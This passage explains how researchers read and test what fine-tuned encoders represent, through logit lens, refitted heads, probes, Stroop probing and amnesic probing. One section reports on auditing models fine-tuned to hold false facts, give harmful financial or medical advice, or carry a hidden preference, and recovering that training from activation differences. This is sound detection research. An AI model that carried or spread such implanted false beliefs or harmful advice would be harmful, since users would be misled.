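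Almost 14% of the top five words predicted from question vectors were absent from the question but present in the matching passage. Some were related words and others were answers, such as "Motown" for a question about a record label. Ram and colleagues point out that the model might have learned such answers during pretraining or from similar questions in DPR's training data. The head's predictions don't show which of these sources an answer came from.

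#### Adding forgotten words back

DPR sometimes fails on simple questions about unfamiliar people. For "Where was Michael Jack born?", it missed a passage that gave the answer, and the head ranked "michael" low for that passage even though the name was in its title. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia. Among questions that BM25, an older word-matching method, could answer, they found that words shared by the question and passage tended to rank lower when DPR failed. This is a correlation, so the low ranks may result from a poor vector rather than cause the failure.

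Their remedy is to add the text's own words to its vector. For each token t, they search for a vector s(t) that makes BERT's head predict t with high probability. They then average these vectors over the words of a text, giving more weight to rare words, and add the result to the original vector e:

e′ = e + λ · e_lex / ‖e_lex‖

Here e_lex is the weighted average, and λ controls how much of it to add. The addition needs no further training of the retriever. These are some of the results:

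| Test | DPR | With added words |
|---|---|---|
| BEIR, a varied collection of search tasks | 21.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions, simple questions about named things | 49.7 | 65.4 |
| Natural Questions, as included in BEIR | 51.3 | 49.8 |

The BEIR scores measure the quality of the first ten results, and the EntityQuestions score is the percentage of questions with an answer in the first 20 results. The method helped most on unfamiliar material and slightly hurt DPR on the dataset DPR was trained on. A stronger retriever, S-MPNet, improved only from 43.1 to 44.1 on BEIR. BM25 scored 42.9 on BEIR, far above either version of DPR.

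It is tempting to treat this gain as proof that the head reads DPR's vectors correctly. But Ram and colleagues added words to both the question and the passage. If a and b are the additions, the new match score is

(e_q + a) · (e_p + b) = e_q · e_p + e_q · b + a · e_p + a · b

The last term, a · b, rises when the two texts share rare words, whatever DPR's own vectors represent. Even an arbitrary fixed vector for each word would have this effect. One of the researchers' comparisons suggests that this effect explains much of the gain. On the development set of EntityQuestions, the full method raised accuracy from 50.4% to 65.2%. When they used BERT's ordinary token embeddings instead of vectors fitted to the head, accuracy still rose to 61.8%, about three-quarters of the full improvement.

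### New content or a newly readable vector

The increase from 16% to 63% shows that DPR's training changed what BERT's head can read from a question's vector, but not how. DPR may have learned new connections between questions and answers, or it may have moved information that BERT already had at the positions of individual words into the one vector the search system uses. Or BERT's vector for the whole text may already have contained the information in a form the head couldn't read.

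The last two explanations are plausible because BERT's head was not trained on whole-text vectors. The low starting figures are therefore weak evidence about whether BERT represented the question's words, since the head would output "judges" at that word's own position.

The ranks of passage words are some evidence that fine-tuning changed more than readability. From BERT to DPR, the mean reciprocal rank of all passage words rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, a factor of 6. For words shared with the question, it rose from 1.4% to 26.1%, a factor of about 19. Words likely to occur in a question should gain more if DPR learned which words matter for search, whereas we might expect similar factors if training only made the whole passage easier to read. But reciprocal ranks don't rise in simple proportion to scores. The comparison also changed the pooling method as well as the training, because the BERT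 baseline averaged hidden states over the whole passage, while DPR uses the classification position.

Training a new head on BERT's pooled vectors could help show what they already contained before fine-tuning. A word may also disappear from the predictions after fine-tuning only because the old head no longer fits the encoder's vectors, so its disappearance doesn't establish that the encoder lost the information.

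Keeping information about words in the vector is also more useful for DPR's task than for the phishing filter's. Matching a question with a passage among millions requires detailed information about both texts, and shared words are a useful clue. The filter only has to separate two classes, and its vector at the classification position could do that with very little information about an email's words. BERT's head may therefore not give readable results there, even though it did for DPR.

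### Embedding models built on decoders

More recently, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, repeated the reading on eight larger embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. These were based on GPT-Neo, OPT, LLaMA and Mistral models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, all pretrained as left-to-right decoders. Six of the embedding models remain left-to-right, while GritLM and LLM2Vec let every position attend to the whole text. The researchers applied each base model's output matrix to the embedding model's text vectors.

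The top tokens were compared with the words of 10,000 Wikipedia texts. For one text about a video game, the tuned models produced words such as "game" and "November". Some also produced "Nintendo", a word that is not in the text, although the text mentions one of the company's consoles. The original models also produced tokens from the text, but mostly uninformative ones such as "and" and "the". Except for LLaMA, both the original and the tuned models usually had at least one word of the text among their top ten tokens, but across all the texts, the tuned models' matching tokens covered a wider range of words.

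Two of the eight models produced readable vectors without any fine-tuning, so readability does not require it. Their text vector is the hidden state at the end of a prompt containing the text followed by a request for its meaning "in one word". At that point a next-token model is about to produce a word that summarises the text, so a readable vector is expected.

Nie and colleagues found the main directions in which each original model's text vectors extend, and measured how much fine-tuning moved the vectors along each one. Their most useful result for attribution is that, in most of the cases they report, by far the largest change was a decrease along the first direction, which accounts for more of the vectors' size than any other. When they adjusted this component of an original model's vectors by hand, those vectors aligned with key words of the text much as the tuned ones did.

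An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the first component adds 6 points to the score of "the" and 1 point to that of "game", and the rest of the vector adds 0 and 4. "The" ranks first, by 6 points to 5. If fine-tuning halves the first component and leaves the rest of the vector, which favours "game", unchanged, the scores become 3 and 4.5, and "game" ranks first.

This supports the view that some of the increase in readability comes from uncovering content that was already there. It doesn't show that the same happened in DPR, which started from a masked encoder and has a more complicated head. Removing a dominant component also may not explain everything else fine-tuning does to a text vector. But the top words can change a lot after fine-tuning even if it adds very little new content.

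An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Token*, turned the observation into a training method. Their model also starts from a decoder, and they train it to give high probability to a text's key words through the original output matrix, which they keep fixed. The target words come from the text itself in the first stage, and the original model supplies related words as well in the second. They then discard the output matrix and use the text vectors for tasks such as search. On a standard benchmark, they report results competitive with those of LLM2Vec's unsupervised version.

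Text2Token's training rewarded key words, so finding them in its readings is not a discovery about the model. DPR's readable vectors were more surprising because its training did not aim for readability. Text2Token's success suggests that training a model to produce readable vectors can also make them useful. But useful vectors need not be readable, since any vector space can be rotated without changing the dot products between texts.

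### Decoding the difference between two models

If most of a reading comes from the base model, an obvious response is to subtract the base model before reading. Minder and colleagues did this with 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, all decoders with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad financial or medical advice. The researchers ran each tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 ordinary texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and took the difference between their hidden states in a middle layer:

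δ = h_tuned − h_base

They averaged δ over all the texts at each of the first five positions, then turned the averages into words using the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope, which gave better results, inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats pairs of tokens and reads what the model predicts next.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the decoded words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, they included "cat" and "kitty". The researchers used another language model, which was given the purpose of the training, to rate whether each of the top 20 words was relevant. At the best position, the average share of relevant words ranged from 20% to 80% across types of fine-tuning and models. As baselines, the researchers also decoded the average hidden states of the original and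 tuned models without subtracting one from the other.

Minder and colleagues then gave an AI agent the decoded words, along with text that the model generated when they added δ to its hidden states, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. With up to five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without access to the differences did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The differences also affected the models' behavior. When the researchers replaced the part of a tuned model's state that lay along δ with the base model's, the three models they tested became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data.

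Subtraction removes inherited knowledge, because anything the two models represent identically cancels out. In the two-number example, δ for the phishing email is (0, 3), so "scam" and "receipt" both score 0. The investigator would correctly conclude that fine-tuning contributed nothing to the gap between the two words.

There are several obstacles to using this method on a phishing filter, however. The strong traces seem to be specific to narrow training. Ordinary chat training left few or none, and mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened them considerably. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because if every training document is about the same subject, the model can improve its predictions by always representing that subject, even when the text is about something else.

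A filter trained on two kinds of email may have no such constant shift. In the example, δ is (0, 3) for phishing and (0, −3) for ordinary mail, so its average over equal numbers of the two is zero. The investigator would have to average δ separately for each class. She would also have to choose the right starting model. If the company began with an encoder that someone else had already fine-tuned, subtracting the original BERT would attribute both rounds of training to the company.

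Feeding δ, the difference between the two models' hidden states, into BERT's head would not give the difference between their scores, because the head's GELU is not linear. The head was also not trained on such differences. The investigator can instead subtract the two models' transformed states z, as Xu and colleagues did for prompts with and without a subject. A difference in z could still come from either new content or a change in how well the head fits the filter.

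### Encoders tuned through their own head

Fine-tuning can keep the masked-token head. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, trained ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, a 395-million-parameter encoder, to answer questions by filling in a mask. They used 20 million examples with one-token answers from FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. Each input ends with a special marker and a mask, and the token predicted at the mask is the model's answer.

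Part of the recipe came from a bug. The researchers meant to mix in 20% ordinary masked-word training, but the code made the mask token itself the correct answer in those examples. The faulty version did better than the corrected one on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (43.1% against 41.8%), and repeated runs gave the same result. A model trained only on answers scored 37.1%.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on seven classification tasks, again through the masked-token head. It averaged 84.67%, against 84.39% for ModernBERT-Large with an ordinary classifier. The difference is too small to favour either approach, particularly as the instruction-tuned model had received 20 million extra training examples and the researchers did only a minimal search for good settings. But the result suggests that keeping the masked-token head need not reduce accuracy.

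If the company had built its filter this way, the head would be part of the filter. Training would have fitted the body to predict "scam" or "letter" at the mask, and the email system would act on that prediction. Every input would include the phrase, so the investigator would be reading the same hidden state that the filter uses. Because the predicted word would be the classification, she would not need to ask whether the two were related.

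She would still need the base model to find out what fine-tuning had added, since it might already predict "scam" for the same emails. The word also might not have its usual meaning. Clavié and colleagues use letters such as "A" and "B" as answers when no single token describes an option, and the model learns to predict them because training rewards it. A company could train a filter to answer "receipt" for phishing and "scam" for ordinary mail, and with enough examples it might become just as accurate. She can learn the filter's decision from the predicted word, but not which features of the email led to it.

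The approach also seems to depend on the encoder. Clavié and colleagues applied the same instruction training to RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with about as many parameters as ModernBERT. Without task-specific training, RoBERTa-Large averaged 26.4% on four tests, against 47.8% for ModernBERT. A third encoder, with a modern design but less varied pretraining data, averaged 35.4%. Clavié and colleagues suspect that the variety of the pretraining text matters more than the architecture, but the three models differ in several ways, so the comparison can't confirm this. One of the four tests also had only 50 examples.

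## Why a concept can be present and the probe miss it

In the two-number example, the base model's head kept predicting "scam" although the filter didn't use the information behind that word. The opposite error is also possible, where the head shows no preference for "scam" even though the filter's hidden states perfectly separate phishing from ordinary mail.

### The same information on another axis

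Suppose the starting states are the same as before, the embeddings for "scam" and "receipt" are still (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the classifier still uses only the second number of each state. This time, fine-tuning rotates both states by 90 degrees, to (0, 2) and (0, −2).

| Email and stage | Hidden state | "Scam" | "Receipt" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, before | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
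| Phishing, after | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary, before | (−2, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary, after | (0, −2) | 0 | 0 | −2 |

After the turn, the base model's head scores the two words equally for both emails, so its reading no longer depends on the email. The classifier gets both emails right, giving one an 88% probability of phishing and the other 12%. The two states are 4 apart, as they were before fine-tuning. A head with the embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1) would restore the original readings exactly.

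Smaller turns weaken the reading gradually. If the states turn through an angle θ, the logit for "scam" exceeds the logit for "receipt" by 4 cos θ for the phishing email. At 60 degrees the difference is 2, which makes "scam" about 7 times as probable as "receipt", compared with 55 times when there is no turn. Beyond 90 degrees the difference is negative, and the head gives "receipt" the higher probability for the phishing email and "scam" the higher probability for the ordinary one.

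When a head borrowed from the base model fails to recover information from the encoder, the encoder may therefore still contain that information in a form the head cannot read.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce an exact rotation, because the loss pushes states along the classifier's weight vector rather than erasing the first number. But normalisation can have nearly the same effect. Suppose each state must have a length of 2, and training adds 3 to the second number of the phishing state. Rescaling (2, 3) to that length gives about (1.1, 1.7), and the lead of "scam" falls from 4 to 2.2. If training adds 20 instead, the state becomes about (0.2, 2.0) and the lead is only 0.4. The old information is still there, and a comparison over many emails might detect it, but in a single email, noise from the rest of the text could easily hide it.

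### A new head for every layer

If the old head no longer fits, an investigator can train a new masked-token head (a *refitted head*) on the frozen encoder's hidden states. *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2020) did this for every layer of the smaller BERT and of six fine-tuned versions. One version was trained to rank passages for a search query, two to answer questions by marking the answer in a passage, and one to recognise named entities such as people and places. The other two had only been given more masked-word training on new text.

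Each new head had the same design as BERT's own head and started from that head's pretrained weights. The researchers trained each one to restore masked words in about two million words of Wikipedia text, then tested it on LAMA's fill-in-the-blank facts. In an extended article with the same title, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) also measured how well the last layer of each model supported ordinary masked-word prediction.

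The first three columns of numbers below are percentages for the 41 Wikidata relations in LAMA. The last column is the average loss on masked Wikipedia words, where lower is better.

| Model | Facts, last layer | Facts, all layers | Relations read better earlier | Word loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base BERT | 29 | 34 | 7 | 2.12 |
| Ranking | 23 | 29 | 2 | 2.06 |
| Questions, SQuAD 2 | 10 | 19 | 17 | 2.78 |
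| Questions, SQuAD 1 | 6 | 15 | 43 | 2.93 |
| Entity recognition | – | – | 26 | 3.76 |
| Masked words, SQuAD | 15 | 23 | 12 | 1.76 |
| Masked words, MS MARCO | 14 | 21 | 10 | 1.93 |

Up to layer 6, the ranking model, the entity recogniser and the SQuAD 2 model scored about the same as base BERT. After that, base BERT's score climbed steeply, the ranking model followed it most closely, and the other two fell behind.

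Wallat and colleagues counted a relation as forgotten in the last layer if an earlier layer scored higher on it. This happened for 1 of 41 relations (2%) in the ranking model and about 18 (43%) in the SQuAD 1 model. The figure was 17% for the other question-answering model, which had trained on the same passages plus 50,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers suggest that a harder task forces the model to keep more factual knowledge in its last layers.

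These percentages compare each model's layers with one another, so the 2% doesn't mean that the ranking model kept 98% of base BERT's knowledge. Its last-layer score was 23%, against 29% for base BERT. A fact-by-fact comparison in the extended article found a larger loss. Averaged over the four parts of LAMA, the ranking model failed at every layer on about 35% of the facts that base BERT predicted correctly at some layer. For the SQuAD 1 model, this figure was 55%. Each model also correctly predicted some facts that base BERT missed at every layer, equal to about 16% of base BERT's total. Two heads trained separately on the same frozen states would probably differ on some facts too, so part of these gains and losses may come from the heads.

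Some information becomes harder to read even without fine-tuning. For "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]", base BERT ranked the correct answer, "Philadelphia", first at layer 10 but 26th at the last layer. The all-layers column is ambiguous, however. Wallat and colleagues' formula takes the best layer's score, but their text refers to correct predictions at any layer. Base BERT's average rises through the last layer, which fits the second description better. Under that description, each fact had twelve chances to count as known, so some of the increase from 29% to 34% may be luck.

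#### Forgotten or hard to retrieve

A low score does not necessarily mean that a fine-tuned model has lost knowledge. Fine-tuning can replace facts with information about the new task, but the new training objective may also conflict with masked-word prediction, making surviving knowledge hard to retrieve through a head that predicts masked words.

The word losses help to separate these cases. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.12 means that base BERT gave the right word a typical probability of about 12%, compared with about 2% for the entity recogniser. The recogniser's refitted head predicted words poorly in general, so its low scores on facts are weak evidence that it had lost factual knowledge in particular. The comparison is also less reliable because the 2020 paper describes the recogniser as cased (it distinguishes capital letters), while the base model was uncased.

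The two models with extra masked-word training are better evidence of real forgetting. They predicted masked words in Wikipedia text better than base BERT, yet their last layers scored about half as high as base BERT's on facts. A general mismatch between head and body can hardly explain the lower scores. The ranking model's loss of 2.06 is harder to interpret because the researchers retrained its head on the Wikipedia collection used for the test, while base BERT apparently kept its original head.

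Training on ranking also preserved more readable facts than masked-word training on text from the same search collection, scoring 23% at the last layer compared with 14%. Wallat and colleagues suggest that ranking depends on relations between things mentioned in the query and the passage. That would fit the result for DPR, the other search encoder, whose vectors remained readable through BERT's original head.

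### What the refitted head may supply

Replacing the head solves the problem of fit but again makes it unclear how much of the reading comes from the probe. A refitted head has about 24 million weights, most of them in the 30,000 word vectors. One pass over the training text provides only about 300,000 masked positions, so the head has ample capacity to memorise.

A head is limited in what it can usefully memorise because it receives only one hidden state, not the prompt itself. If that state indicates only that the missing word is a city, the head can learn that "London" is a common answer and get some facts right. To learn where a particular person was born, it would need a state that identifies the person and a training sentence that gives the birthplace. This is possible, since the training text and many of LAMA's facts both come from Wikipedia, but it probably accounts for fewer correct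 answers than predicting common words does.

The starting weights may also matter. In the 2020 paper, heads that started from random weights did about as well as the others in the early and middle layers but worse in the last few. The extended article, however, reports that a random start made no significant difference except to training time. If the earlier result is right, the heads for the last few layers relied partly on what the original head had learned in pretraining, and training on two million words was not enough to replace it.

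Every model received a head trained in much the same way, so comparing the models should cancel part of the head's contribution. Some will remain, because some hidden states are easier to learn from than others. An investigator could estimate what remains by fitting a head to a body with random weights, as Zhong and colleagues did for trained prompts.

She could also train just one matrix in front of the old head, as in the tuned lens. A rotation is a single matrix, so this could undo it without changing any word vector. She would have to train it to predict the masked words themselves, because the filter has no word predictions of its own to train the matrix on. If this restores "scam", it is harder to argue that 23 million new weights in the word vectors supplied the concept. If it fails, the change may have been too complicated for a single matrix to undo.

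### Where fine-tuning changes BERT

*Representation drift* is the change that fine-tuning makes in how hidden states encode information. The more drift there is at a layer, the less reliable a head or translator trained on the base model is there.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, measured drift in versions of the smaller BERT tuned for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions, and working out the grammatical structure of sentences. For 5,000 tokens, they calculated the similarity between each pair of hidden states within the base model, did the same within each tuned model, and correlated the two sets of similarities.

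Most of the change was in the top layers, but how far down it reached depended on the task. The inference model still had a similarity score of 0.84 with the base model at the second-to-last layer. The question-answering model stayed close to the base up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge around layer 4 or 5. Freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning gave a consistent result, since the inference model's accuracy didn't drop much unless the last two layers were frozen too.

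Fine-tuning largely preserved the information. Merchant and colleagues trained small networks to predict eight kinds of linguistic label from the frozen states, such as parts of speech and the roles of words in an event. No score fell by more than three points after fine-tuning, while a BERT with random weights scored between 6 and 41 points below the base model.

But neither result shows that the base model's masked-token head would still work. Their similarity measure compares states only with others from the same model, so it can't detect a rotation. In the two-number example, the phishing and ordinary states point in opposite directions both before and after the turn, so the measure would show no change even though the borrowed head can no longer distinguish the emails. The small networks don't show that the head would work either, because the researchers trained them afresh on each model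 and they could adapt to a new arrangement.

#### Distances between labels

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, looked at how far apart fine-tuning places examples with different labels. In the smaller BERT, a linear classifier could already have separated the labels in four of their five tasks without any change to the encoder. Fine-tuning still pushed the groups further apart. Their relative positions remained recognisable, since the distances between groups before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5 even in the higher layers.

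Lower layers also moved, but much less, and mostly in the same few directions for every label. When the researchers projected the movements onto two dimensions, the values ranged from about −3 to 3 at layer 2 and from about −12 to 13 at layer 12.

Their most useful experiment for the phishing case shows how fine-tuning affects distinctions that the new task doesn't need. On base BERT, a newly trained classifier identified the function of a preposition, such as whether "in" refers to a place or a time, with 87.75% accuracy. After fine-tuning on parts of speech, which gives all prepositions the same label, each of the 40 functions moved closer to its nearest neighbour and accuracy fell to 83.24%. Fine-tuning on a related preposition task instead raised accuracy to 88.53%.

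A probe may sometimes miss a concept because fine-tuning has made the concept harder to recover. If the company's filter treats fake invoices and fake bank notices alike, training may make their representations more similar, and even a new head may then separate them less reliably. But the loss in this experiment was modest, and the preposition functions remained linearly separable in the examples the researchers analysed.

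#### A comparison with sparse autoencoders

Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, compared the content of the layers as well as their geometry. Nadipalli fine-tuned the smaller BERT on film reviews, app reviews and news headlines, then studied it mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a longer list of numbers while keeping most of them close to zero. Researchers hope that each of these numbers, or features, will correspond to something they can recognise. Nadipalli trained autoencoders at layers 3, 6 and 12 and examined the three features that varied most.

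In the first layers, the tuned model's average hidden state pointed in almost the same direction as the base model's. Similarity then declined gradually, with a marked drop after layer 10. But the models' leading features already differed at layer 3. In the base model, they responded mainly to general words such as articles and prepositions. After tuning on film reviews, they responded strongly to "cast", "plot" and "director".

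These two findings can both be right, because averaging can hide a change. If every state in the two-number example also had a third number, always 10, the average of the phishing and ordinary states would be (0, 0, 10) both before and after the turn, so the cosine similarity between the averages would be exactly 1. But three features out of 1,024, interpreted by eye, are weak evidence that layer 3 as a whole became specialised. Two autoencoders may also divide up similar hidden states differently, which could make their leading features look different even if BERT had barely changed.

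#### How far the studies agree

All four lines of work support the view that fine-tuning changes BERT's later layers most. They also give some support to treating the first half of the network as fairly stable for tasks like classification, although the parsing result and Nadipalli's features show that this doesn't always hold. They differ more on how much information is lost. Merchant and colleagues found only small losses in linguistic labels, while Wallat and colleagues found large losses in readable facts. Both can be true, since a model may keep the grammar of a sentence without keeping the particular word that completes it. The methods also differ in difficulty, since a small network only has to choose among a few labels, while a head has to rank one word above 30,000 others.

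None of these studies directly measured how far the directions used by BERT's original head had rotated. All of them, including Nadipalli (2025), used BERT models, so the layer numbers may not apply to newer encoders such as ModernBERT.

A translator trained on the base model should fit the filter best in the early and middle layers, where the two models are most alike, but any reading there is also more likely to reflect something inherited from the base model. The investigator would most expect to find the effects of the company's training in the last layers, where tools from the base model are least reliable.

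Refitting the head on Wikipedia may not solve this. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed hidden states much more for text like the fine-tuning data than for Wikipedia sentences. A head refitted on Wikipedia would therefore adapt to states that had changed relatively little, and could still fail on emails. She could instead refit it on ordinary emails, without their phishing labels. But if some of those emails quote frauds and call them scams, the head itself may learn the connection, so she should keep them out of its training text.

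### Readings that need no masked-token head

If she only wants to know whether the hidden states contain a distinction, she can avoid predicting words altogether. A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on frozen hidden states. For a state h, it calculates

P(concept present) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. On the rotated emails, it would find a w close to (0, 1) in direction and separate them perfectly.

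A probe is trained on labelled examples, and the labels determine what it can find. If a researcher studying a company's email classifier labels emails as phishing or legitimate, the probe will mostly recover the distinction the classifier already makes. Labels for something else, such as whether the sender pretends to be a bank, would tell her more. She would still need a control task to check how much the probe had learned by itself rather than read from the encoder. Unlike masked-token prediction, a probe also doesn't output a word, so one trained to detect "pretends to be a bank" may instead detect the names of banks.

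#### The classifier as a lens

She could also use the company's own classifier as a lens. She can apply it to the state at the classification position after every layer, rather than only the last, and see when the probability of phishing rises. At the last layer, this requires no components from another model, because the classifier and the filter's body were trained together.

*Bertographer*, an undated tool for inspecting encoder classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa, shows both kinds of reading for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. It displays each head's logit-lens reading over the vocabulary beside a "vote" for one of the classes. The display may suggest where to look, but the votes need the same validation as the words.

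At earlier layers, the classifier has the same weakness as the masked-token head, because it was trained only on the final layer. Suppose the filter represents the phishing email as (2, 0) at layer 6 and as (0, 2) at layer 12. The base model's head gives "scam" a large lead at layer 6 and none at layer 12, while the classifier gives a 50% probability of phishing at layer 6 and 88% at layer 12. The email is equally distinguishable at both layers, but a reader might conclude from the head that the information disappeared, or from the classifier that it emerged late.

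Training a separate classifier at each layer would avoid this error, but it would show what can be learned at that layer, which may differ from what the full model does there. Merchant and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned shortened versions of BERT and found that five layers were enough to answer questions nearly as well as the full model. Five layers can learn the task, but a full-length model might still do the same work in later layers.

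#### Stroop probing

Some encoders never had a masked-token head. CLIP, for example, consists of a text encoder and an image encoder trained together to give matching captions and pictures similar vectors. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) introduced *Stroop probing* to test what CLIP's text encoder has learned. The method is named after the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour.

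The method compares whole-text vectors:

1. Write a phrase with an empty slot, such as "A picture of a ___ banana", and compute its vector v(empty). If the encoder has no mask token, put a fixed filler token in the slot.
2. Put a candidate word c in the slot and compute the new vector v(c).
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between v(empty) and v(c).
4. Repeat this for every candidate and choose the word with the highest similarity.

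Stroop probing relies on the assumption that an unsurprising word, such as "yellow", changes the representation of the phrase less than "purple" would. The vectors being compared come from the same encoder, so rotating all its vectors would leave every similarity unchanged. The method therefore avoids the problem in the two-number example without any training.

Alper and colleagues compared CLIP under this method with text-only models that they read through their masked-token heads. These are some of the results, in percent correct, using the best prompt for each model:

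| Task | BERT-base, masked word | CLIP, Stroop probing |
|---|---|---|
| Typical colours, nine choices | 35.3 | 84.3 |
| Typical shapes, three choices | 55.9 | 79.8 |
| Missing place names | 19.8 | 0.9 |
| Missing verbs, ten choices | 89.8 | 13.4 |

The colour test contained only 52 words, and choosing the best prompt for each model somewhat inflates all the figures, but the differences are large. The researchers conclude that training with images gave CLIP better visual knowledge, while text-only models did better on language tasks unrelated to vision.

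CLIP's wins on the visual comparisons are safer evidence than its near-random scores elsewhere. Stroop probing did worse than masked-word prediction on BERT and RoBERTa, so CLIP won the visual comparisons despite a weaker method, but the method may account for some of the near-random scores. With a trained linear probe, CLIP scored 0.696 on distinguishing contradiction from entailment between sentences, well above chance (0.5) but below BERT (0.754). That was a different task, so the result doesn't prove that Stroop probing missed knowledge about verbs or places.

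Sentence-BERT, a model trained to produce sentence vectors that can be compared, chose the right verb only 23.7% of the time under Stroop probing. BERT-base chose it 89.8% of the time when tested through its masked-token head. Both the model and the method differed, so the gap can't show that sentence training removed knowledge about verbs.

The investigator could try Stroop probing on the company's filter by placing "This message is a ___." before an email and comparing "scam", "letter" and "reminder" in the blank. She would have to compare results across emails, since some words may change the vector more than others in any email. The method could fail if the filter largely ignores the added phrase, because every candidate would then have a similarity close to 1. The filter might also react to the word "scam" itself, in which case the change in the vector would reflect that reaction, whether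 or not the filter had already represented the email as fraudulent.

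## Whether the encoder uses what the probe reads

A linear probe or a refitted head may find information that the borrowed head misses, but neither can show that the filter uses it. Both read a hidden state without changing anything, so they can only show that the state correlates with a word or a label. In the two-number example, part of the state predicted "scam" well, but the classifier didn't use that part.

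### Readable and used

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding functional if the model relies on it, and spurious if a probe can extract a property from it but the model doesn't rely on it. A property has to be extractable for a model to use it, because the model can't use a property that is missing from its states. But a probe can also extract properties the model doesn't use. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

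Information that matters can also rank low in the vocabulary, because the head scores a state as if the network ended there. The state also affects the output through later layers and through every position that attends to it. In the sentence "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies," BERT needs the information that "boy" is singular to prefer "goes" to "go", and the state at "boy" is the obvious source. An investigator who applies the head to that state will probably read "boy", but she could not see from the ranking that the state also determines the form of a verb five words later.

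Researchers run causal tests on encoders in three main ways: they remove a direction, swap a state between two inputs, or add a direction.

### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from BERT's hidden states as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the states. Its weights w define a direction.
2. Subtract the part of each state h that lies along that direction: h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.
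3. Train another classifier on the changed states and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the changed states to the rest of the model and compare its output with the original output.

For example, if h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), step 2 gives (1, −1). The product w · h falls from 4 to 0, and the part of h at right angles to w does not change.

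Any damage to a state may worsen the model's predictions, even if the model doesn't use the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. If that worsens the predictions as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.

They tested six linguistic properties on the last layer of the smaller BERT, without fine-tuning, and measured how often the model's own prediction head chose the right word at masked positions. Before they removed any property, it was right about 57% of the time.

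| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2 | 78.3 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8 | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 90.7 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
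| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The first row is uninformative. A state has only 768 dimensions, so 820 removals leave nothing to predict words from, and removing random directions does exactly the same damage. Broad parts of speech and named entities give clearer results, because removing either one harms word prediction far more than removing random directions does.

A probe detects phrase boundaries well, yet removing that information at the masks lowers the encoder's prediction accuracy by only about a point. At unmasked words, removal doesn't lower accuracy at all. When information about the start of a phrase was removed, accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties at unmasked words, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal (0.085 on a scale from −1 to 1). Six properties are too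 few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase-boundary results show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the encoder uses the property.

"Unused" here applies to one layer. When the researchers removed phrase boundaries at earlier layers, word prediction at masks worsened most around layers 5 to 7. BERT may use the boundaries in those layers and only retain them afterwards.

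Averages also hide large differences between words. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy on masked determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but accuracy on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. A test of whether BERT needs some property to predict "scam" should therefore measure accuracy on "scam" and similar nouns rather than average over all words.

#### What else removal takes away

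The directions found by the classifiers may also carry other information that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained the part that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%. The check is lenient because the true part of speech of a hidden word is a useful hint that the original model didn't have.

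A later repetition casts more doubt on the size of the effects. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six tests with the original method and with two gentler ones. Mean projection removes just one direction per label, the difference between the average state for that label and the average for all the others. These are the percentages of words that BERT got right at unmasked positions, where it started from 94.1%:

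| Property | Original method | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
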